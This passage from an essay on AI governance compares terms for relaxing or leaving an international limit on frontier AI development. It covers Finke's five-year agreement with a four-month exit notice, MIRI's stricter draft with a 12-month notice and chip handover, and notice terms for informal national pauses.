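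Finke weighs several tests for relaxing a limit. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and developers who expect the limit to expire will spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence, because the dangerous systems would not yet exist. Someone who wanted to prolong the limit could also cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge progress in safety more accurately, but governments may not want to let it decide.

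Finke's solution is a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This postpones the hardest question, which is reasonable while experts disagree about the answer. But if extending the agreement needs everyone's consent, a country that wants to race could refuse and wait for the agreement to expire.

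A member could also leave early, in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members could respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. It would also be just long enough in the earlier example, where a government needs one month to decide and three to restart training. The notice period would be too short if the departing country had secretly prepared or could build faster than expected.

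MIRI's draft sets much stricter terms for leaving. During its 12 months' notice, a departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could use sabotage or even military force. These terms would largely remove the danger of a sudden jump, but a government may refuse to join a treaty that it can leave only by giving up its AI industry. A nuclear power that had decided to race would also probably not hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that stronger versions could let each country shut down the other's chips remotely, or could move important data centres to third countries.

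Informal pledges need exit terms too, because companies can stockpile chips and ideas from the first day. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 had no terms guaranteeing more than the two days' public warning Moscow gave before resuming tests. A government announcing a pause on large training runs could promise 60 days' notice before ending it, publish the number of chips it adds each month, and cap the size of the first run afterwards. Under the International Law Commission's principles, such terms would also help show whether a later withdrawal was arbitrary.
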